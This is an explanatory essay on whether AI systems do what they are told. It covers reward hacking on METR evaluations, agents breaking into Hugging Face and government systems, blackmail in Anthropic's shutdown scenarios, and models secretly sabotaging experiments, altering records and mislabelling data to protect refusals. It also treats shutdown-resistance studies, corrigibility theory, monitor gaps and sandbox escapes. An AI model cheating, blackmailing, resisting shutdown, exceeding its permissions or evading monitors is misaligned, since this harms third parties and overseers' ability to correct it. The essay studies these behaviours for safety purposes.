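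Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success raised the figure above 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers reliable. It adds that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats.

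METR found the result partly reassuring. The cheating was fairly open, and OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the model misbehaving inside the company, which suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model suddenly looked much cleaner, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but it makes a clean record hard to interpret. METR also points out that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on its confidential information, but says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

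In the largest incident of the summer, OpenAI's agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of agents took part. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the agents were trying to complete their assignment, though nobody had authorised an attack on another company.

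Reward hacking may also lead to worse misconduct. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage safety tools and cooperate with malicious actors, although nobody had trained it to do either. The experiment shows that cheating on code can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in products, because it used a laboratory model.

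### A lesson that fitted the training cases

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans amazed crowds by appearing to do sums, stamping a hoof until he reached the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts that his trainer was unknowingly signalling when to stop by breathing out. Stopping at the right number and stopping when the trainer breathed out gave identical results as long as a trainer who knew the answer stood beside him.

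A trained AI system can go wrong in the same way, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The system learns a goal that fits every case in its training but isn't the one its developers intended. Unlike reward hacking, which depends on a faulty score, this can happen even when every score is correct. The fault only appears when circumstances change enough that the two goals would lead to different actions.

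Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" experiments are an example of training that didn't carry over to new circumstances. The researchers put models from many developers into fictional workplaces as agents. In the best-known scenario, a model faced being shut down and had access to emails showing that an employee was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. *Teaching Claude why* reports that the blackmail rate reached 96% for Claude Opus 4.

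That model had received plenty of safety training, but nearly all of it was in conversations where the model had no tools. Anthropic now believes that the good behaviour the model learned in chats didn't extend to work as an agent, where it fell back on patterns from pre-training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, suggests that the model continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This isn't quite a rival goal, but it too arose because training hadn't settled how the model should act in a new situation.

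The attempts to fix this behavior reveal more than the blackmail itself. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well even though they did not resemble the tests.

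Training on near-copies of the tests reduced the model's misbehaviour on those tests but did not improve its behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. It had apparently learned to behave well mainly in situations similar to the original scenario.

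Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. This is progress, and it counts against the idea that such behaviour is built into language models. But the test has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it, and a perfect score is now weaker evidence than it would have been at first.

### Conflicting instructions

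An AI model's developer trains it to follow certain principles, a business that uses it adds its own rules, and the user types a request. When these instructions conflict, the model can't obey all of them, so "it did what it was told" could describe several different outcomes.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for such conflicts by running fictional scenarios 20 times with each model. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory had to help with an experiment after the project leader had overruled its ethical objections. In another, the founder of a failing company asked the agent on his laptop to help him mislead investors. A second AI model judged whether the agent had altered company records to hide evidence against him.

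| Model (20 runs of each scenario) | Interfered with the experiment openly | Interfered secretly | Altered the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Grok 4.3 was more obedient than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the laboratory scenario, and it helped hide the founder's payment to himself in 19 out of 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records but overrode the laboratory's decision in more than half its runs. People who want an AI to do what it is told probably don't want either behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 did fairly well on both, so reducing one fault doesn't have to make the other worse. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because 20 runs is a small sample and they developed the scenarios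 by searching for failures in particular models.

Sometimes GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake. In one run it warned the investors about the founder while he was away, although he had told it to stop taking actions. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help in such a case, but they must not act as law enforcers.

In the study's most carefully controlled experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave models written records in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label each record "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that records labelled "non-compliant" would help to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When it was told that records labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label to the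 same records 3.3% of the time.

When the instructions defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, though it now often refused to give any label. Anthropic's principles permit refusal, which is much better than a false answer. Models from other companies mostly did well, but the records involved values that Anthropic's models are particularly likely to defend, so the other models might have done worse on different material.

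### Are the tests contrived?

In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues at AISI made the best-known criticism of such research. They questioned the claim that AI systems are starting to "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue their own goals. They compared the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers who were fond of the apes collected striking anecdotes and overlooked duller explanations. One chimpanzee, Nim, produced a "sentence" of 16 signs that mostly repeated "give", "orange", "eat" and "me", probably because he had learned that signing a lot brought him fruit.

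Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the research on AI. In the famous story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker it had hired online, a human researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model. In some studies of whether models hide their abilities, researchers had told the models to hide them. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under heavy pressure. A model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down may just be coping with contradictory orders, and they note that nobody would call the same wavering a threat to humanity if the choice were trivial.

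These are fair points about how often misconduct occurs. A scenario that researchers refined until a model failed can show that a failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure would happen in an ordinary office. Models may also respond to the artificial setting. In 12 of its 20 runs of the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It did so more often than any other model, and it also secretly interfered most often.

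The criticism fits the newer evidence less well. The labelling experiment has the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests that nobody had designed to provoke them, and they affected real organisations. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves off stage. Mythos 5 seems to have acted as though the real internet were part of a test, but its malicious software still ran on 15 systems, and it made little difference to the victims whether the model was sincere.

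However, Summerfield and colleagues' caution about hidden goals still holds. They claimed only that the evidence couldn't yet establish scheming, not that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models. Anthropic saw no sign in its July incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete the task they had been given. If anything, these agents pursued their tasks too hard.

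### The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

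The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up when work gets difficult. According to Digital Trends, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent can treat a deliberate restriction and a technical fault alike, as obstacles to get past. Training that rewards persistence may therefore make an agent less likely to respect limits, unless it also includes plenty of cases where the agent should stop and ask.

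News reports of the tests don't give failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how much worse Astra was than the model before it. But the decision shows that OpenAI's tests can catch a fault before it reaches the public. The company had reason to be careful, because its agents had also targeted United Nations and Australian government systems without permission. Rai reports that one experimental model had accessed an Australian health system database.

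### How much does "usually" cover?

The belief that an AI will do what it is told is partly right. In most of the available evidence, AIs complied, including in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, which used a difficult task with the filters off. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Few of those runs may have had a live internet connection, so this isn't the rate at which its models attack strangers when they have the chance. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found one more incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate check of recent internal tests, which found no further compromise of outside systems.

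Developers also publish risk reports and "system cards", documents that describe how a model performed in testing. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, although in rare cases the model had sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model appeared to be its best-aligned release so far, but that it could still take concerning actions to get around obstacles. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

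A developer can report that a new model behaves better and poses more risk without contradicting itself. If the new model breaks its instructions half as often per task as the old one but does ten times as many tasks, the number of breaches rises fivefold. More capable models can also do more damage with each breach. The ratings are the developer's own, so they deserve less weight than an independent assessment, but raising its own risk rating does not make a company look better.

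In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarizes Anthropic's monitoring, which found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. The share of jobs with a breach can be higher, because an agent may produce hundreds of outputs in one job. If breaches occurred at random in exactly 0.01% of outputs, a job with 200 outputs would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one breach.

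An AI system that follows instructions in 99.9% of tasks would still breach them 1,000 times in a million tasks. That rate would be excellent for a person, but a popular AI system may handle a million tasks very quickly. Most breaches would probably be trivial, such as sending an email that the user would rather have checked first. If one in a hundred did serious harm, there would be ten serious cases.

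Breaches may also come in clusters, because copies of an AI model have the same weights. A situation that leads one copy to commit a breach is likely to do the same to others, whereas a thousand clerks who each make one mistake a year will mostly make different mistakes on different days. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined a single attack.

Rare breaches are hard to rule out by testing. If a model behaves well in all 20 runs of a scenario, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, according to the method Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a breach, and those runs have to resemble the work the model will do.

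## Can people simply switch it off?

People can switch off today's leading AI systems. These systems run on specialised chips in data centres, and a company can stop them by cutting the power, the network connection or its customers' access. OpenAI says it can already take its public services offline, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”*, 2026).

Switching off an AI system may not be simple. Someone has to notice the problem in time, the system has to be running only where they can reach it, and they need the authority to stop it and a reason to accept the downsides. The system also must not prevent the shutdown. Theorists have worked mostly on that last condition, although the others have caused more trouble in practice so far.

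### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would have reasons to resist by default. This requires more than obeying an off switch. A corrigible system tolerates or helps attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. A program that shuts down on request but leaves a copy of itself running elsewhere would fail the last requirement.

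Corrigibility is appealing because developers wouldn't have to get everything else right first. If a system's goals turned out to be slightly wrong, people could stop it and try again. Nayebi (2026) contrasts corrigibility with trying to specify all of human value.

It is surprisingly hard to write a goal that produces this behaviour. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its job, and its programmers add a score for shutting down when someone presses a button. If shutting down scores 5, the agent does better by keeping people away from the button. If it scores 15, the agent does better by pressing the button itself, or by alarming people until they press it. At exactly 10, the agent has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues analysed several more sophisticated proposals, and none met all their requirements. MIRI, the institute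 where three of the four authors worked, called the problem "wide-open" in its announcement, *New paper* (2014).

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio address, Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off.

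Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the human to either allow the action or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human if it is a good idea and −20 if it is a bad one, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if she never errs, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone.

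At 95% confidence, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.5, so the robot still waits. But if the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

0.95 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.05 × *e* × 20 = 9.5 − 10.5*e*

This is more than 8.5 only if *e* is below about 9.5%.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Waiting stops paying when the human's error rate exceeds |
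|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 42.9% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

With a more error-prone human, the 60% robot would switch itself off, while the other two would go ahead without asking. The robot defers because the human's decision is evidence of whether the action is good. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself whether to act or switch off.

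Sometimes the robot should overrule the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a machine that is confident and mistaken could also overrule a sensible adult. The researchers' calculations assume a milder kind of human error, in which people mostly choose wrongly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

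The game shows that a machine with a goal needn't resist a shutdown. But it assumes that the robot already aims at the human's good, which is much of what alignment is supposed to achieve. It also assumes that waiting doesn't lower the payoff. If the delay lowered it by more than 1 in the example, the 95% robot would act without waiting, even if the human's judgment were perfect.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found another weakness. The robot's incentive to obey depends on its programmers having given it a sound picture of what people might want, and he showed that a programming error can remove that incentive. Suppose, in the example above, that an error led the robot to rule out the bad case. It could then interpret a press of the switch only as a human mistake, and it would expect to do better by ignoring her if she ever made mistakes. The robot would be least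 willing to stop when the switch was most needed.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An object that does nothing meets the first two requirements, but it is difficult to meet all three. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from almost the same requirements and treats the problem as a version of a game in which a machine assists a person.

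Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Most of the assumptions are ordinary rules of consistent choice, such as having no circular preferences. The most debatable one is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them.

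In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Thornley's proof but denies that it shows much about catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street than leave it, but drops it when he asks. He argues that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to shut down is new information suggesting that carrying on might do serious harm, and an agent that cared at all about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply. Thorstad adds that an agent could be far from perfectly aligned and still stop when people urgently warned it of a disaster.

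This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem alone proves that AI will resist. But the dog already has suitable values, as does Thorstad when he declines to rob a bank, whereas an AI system may not have them. Even an AI system with suitable values might decide that the people who wanted to stop it were mistaken, as in Carey's cases.

Thorstad also rejects an assumption behind Krakovna and Kramar's proof that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown. They treat every goal that fits the agent's training as equally likely. By that reasoning, he says, learning not to steal garden snakes would not make a person any less likely to steal an albino one if she had never seen one before. Language models do carry lessons over to new cases, but unevenly. Anthropic found that good behaviour learned in chats did not carry over when the model worked as an agent.

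Thornley's proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent does as well as it can in whatever time it has, and gains nothing by extending that time. According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to delay their own shutdown. They measured an agent's "neutrality" as

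−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible length of run. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the maximum. They also collected nearly as many coins as anyone could in a run of the length they had chosen.

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent collects fewer coins. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two, a neutral agent averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 2. If the long run offers a hundred, the averages are 50.5 and 100. An owner who decided how long the agent ran would avoid this loss. But a delivery robot with no preference about how long it lasted might also take little care to avoid lorries. And agents on a grid are much simpler than language models, so the method still needs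 a lot more work.

### Why some models interfered with shutdown

In tests by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, some models interfered with their own shutdown. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and two co-authors, attributes the behaviour to unfinished tasks. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, traced it instead to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told to complete a task, and the shutdown notice didn't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more.

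Thorstad reports that the three models the DeepMind researchers tested stopped resisting shutdown once clearer instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when the researchers told them that shutdown would lead to their deletion and replacement by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more in that case, so this is strong evidence against a survival drive in these models.

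Palisade had also tried telling models more clearly to allow the shutdown. This reduced interference to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but left it at 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when Palisade told it that the instruction took priority over everything else. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining interference came from one model out of thirteen, and that the study used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake.

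Under both explanations, a model put its unfinished task ahead of the shutdown until someone explicitly told it not to. That is much less alarming than a wish to live, but it still makes an off switch less reliable, because a person with two minutes to stop an agent may not word the order carefully.

Whether a model would cooperate with a shutdown matters only if the shutdown method requires its cooperation, and cutting the power to the building does not.

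### Noticing in time

A problem can go unnoticed for some time. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not know about any intrusion until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described its new monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. Under the new system, automatic detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore have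 most of an hour to act before it is paused, and software can do a lot in that time.

The system was quicker in September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. 北京商报 reports that the monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI has since made the final step much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing more output. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that another AI model monitors each leading model in training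 and can trigger a stop without waiting for a person to read an alert.

A fast off switch depends on monitoring to trigger it, and OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, which gives any company a reason to monitor less.

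### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't switch those copies off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed such a release in July 2025 for more safety tests. He explained that nobody can pull the weights back once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*.

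On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a downloadable model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop. Fairly few machines can therefore run it, and each has an owner. But the owners are many organisations in many countries, and no single person can order all the machines to be switched off.

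A company that keeps a model's weights secret controls the model only while they stay secret. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the weights harder to steal.

A more dramatic version of this worry spread in September, when people claimed online that AI had already hidden instructions for copying itself across the internet. 北京商报 traced the claim to Andrew Yang, a former American presidential candidate, who had repeated an unnamed laboratory chief's opinion in an interview. OpenAI did not confirm it. The company did publish research on malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another through the text they produce, but it had created these in a simulation and saw no effect on the outside world. Such instructions copy text rather than the model, so an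 agent that picked one up would still stop if the company withdrew the model behind it.

### What the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026. These are the best cases so far of people using an off switch for safety reasons.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Customer products and some research | Some work resumed under stricter security, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold |
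| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Due to resume in January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |

OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the flaws it had found and barred the models from the internet before training restarted. It said the tests had found no easy way out that agents could also have hidden from its monitors.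 The training run in which the original incident happened will not restart.

These pauses count against the idea that a company in a race will never stop. OpenAI paused twice in three months, and had promised in another statement to slow or stop work on any system it couldn't adequately safeguard. The first pause came at an awkward time. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter and that its investors were disappointed with its growth. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

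But no company in these cases switched off a product that people were using, which would be harder. If a hospital relies on a model to sort its referrals, the manager who can shut it down has to weigh the certain harm of delaying patients today against the possible harm of leaving the model running. The more work people hand over to AI, the more evidence she will probably want before acting. OpenAI's decision to keep ChatGPT running was reasonable, since the trouble was in its research systems, but it means nobody knows yet how a company would behave if the trouble were in the product.

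The companies also chose the length and terms of their own pauses. Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay to pre-training, and that the delay allowed the company to find and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

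Outsiders can't easily check any of this. 刘 quotes internet users who asked what evidence would let the public confirm that OpenAI had met its own standards, and others who suspected that companies might say "paused for safety" to excuse training that was going badly. There is no sign that either company did this, but the suspicion is hard to disprove.

Neither company has called a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported in late November that employees at both companies described some unreleased models as harder to control, and that stopping the training of more advanced models was one option under discussion. OpenAI had released two new models the week before.

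Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply, and wants regulators to be able to block the release of a model that is too dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on a limit to their models' abilities until they can monitor them better. His suggested measures include the pre-training penalty, which shows how well a model predicts text. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that companies measure this on different data, and that post-training can make a model more capable without changing its score. For now, each company decides for itself whether to stop, and bears the financial cost if it does.

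### Where an off switch could work

The AI Policy Institute found 86% support for an off switch. It distinguishes between controls on the hardware that AI needs, controls on a model in use, and control of the data centre itself. OpenAI's Control Room adds a narrower control that stops a single job.

| What people stop | How | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| One job | Refuse to produce the model's next output | Other jobs, including any that bypass the system |
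| A model in use | Withdraw customers' access, or restrict what the model can do | Copies of the weights on other people's machines |
| A data centre | Cut the power, the network or physical access | Systems running in other data centres |
| The supply of computing power | License advanced chips, or require chips that can prove to an outsider what they are | Chips already in use without such controls |

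Engineers can use the narrow switches on a suspicion, because stopping one research job inconveniences only a few people. But these switches are software, and a capable agent might find a way around them, as OpenAI's agents did with other barriers when the company asked them to try. Cutting the power doesn't depend on that software, but it also cuts off every other customer in the building, so people will hesitate longer before doing it. Controls on chips could prevent someone from training a dangerous model next year, but they work too slowly to be much use against an agent that is already misbehaving.

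Restricting an AI agent may often be better than shutting it down. An operator who isn't sure what an agent is doing could cut off its internet access and let the rest of its work continue, much as OpenAI did when it resumed training without a connection.

Designers must also decide what happens when the off switch fails. Control Room blocks the models' output if it fails or someone tampers with it, so an agent that sabotaged it would only cause its own shutdown. This suits a research laboratory, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. In a hospital, the same design would let a software fault or a hacker cut off a service that patients depend on.

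## Does a human in the loop keep people in control?

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 American adults how they would want medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both the AI and a human, 14% only a human, and 3% only the AI.

Most of the 81% presumably want the human to catch the AI's mistakes. Whether she does depends on what her job is, how good she is at it, and how many scans she has to review. Strictly, a human in the loop is someone who must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect, but people also use the phrase for much looser arrangements.

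### Approving, monitoring and setting the rules

A hospital could have a radiologist look at every scan and sign the AI's report before anyone acts on it. She would then be in the loop in the strict sense. Alternatively, the AI could send its reports straight to the patients' doctors while the radiologist monitors the reports and steps in when something looks wrong, but the doctors may then act on any mistake she overlooks.

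The hospital's managers have a different and more powerful kind of control over the AI than the radiologist does, even if they never see a scan. They decide which scans the AI may read, how often someone checks its work, and how many errors would make them withdraw it.

Each kind of oversight can fail while the others work. A radiologist may check every report carefully in a hospital that should never have bought the software. And good rules do little for patients if the staff have no time to follow them.

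### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It can lead a radiologist to miss a tumour because the software raised no alert, or to follow the software's advice when the scan contradicts it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research in which even experts showed this bias. It persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

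Some of his examples come from police work. London officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based only on a match that was clearly wrong.

People also overrule good advice. American judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has pushed up detention rates, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. So people need to know when to trust machines, and telling them to trust machines less wouldn't be enough. Knowing when to trust them is hard without some independent idea of the right answer, but it is possible. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

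### When adding a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

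The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two beat either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
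|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling an AI that can distinguish them.

The result also depended on the kind of task. Combinations showed a performance loss when people had to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to show a gain when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

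Quinnipiac's question describes a decision the AI makes better than the human, and human-AI combinations did worst on such decisions. Going by the average results, most respondents chose an arrangement that would make their diagnosis less accurate. But results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict what would happen in a particular hospital. An average score also counts all mistakes equally. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI on several minor findings but catches one tumour it missed may still be worth having, even though overall accuracy falls.

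A newer analysis by the same researchers covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. In a hospital, for example, the AI might measure the tumours while the radiologist decides what to do about them. The experiments weren't designed to test this, so the difference could have another cause.

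*AutoAnalysis* is an example of limited human oversight. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. More often than not, a sample of that size would include no papers with a fault affecting one paper in fifty. The researchers describe this as a sanity check and want larger, independent checks.

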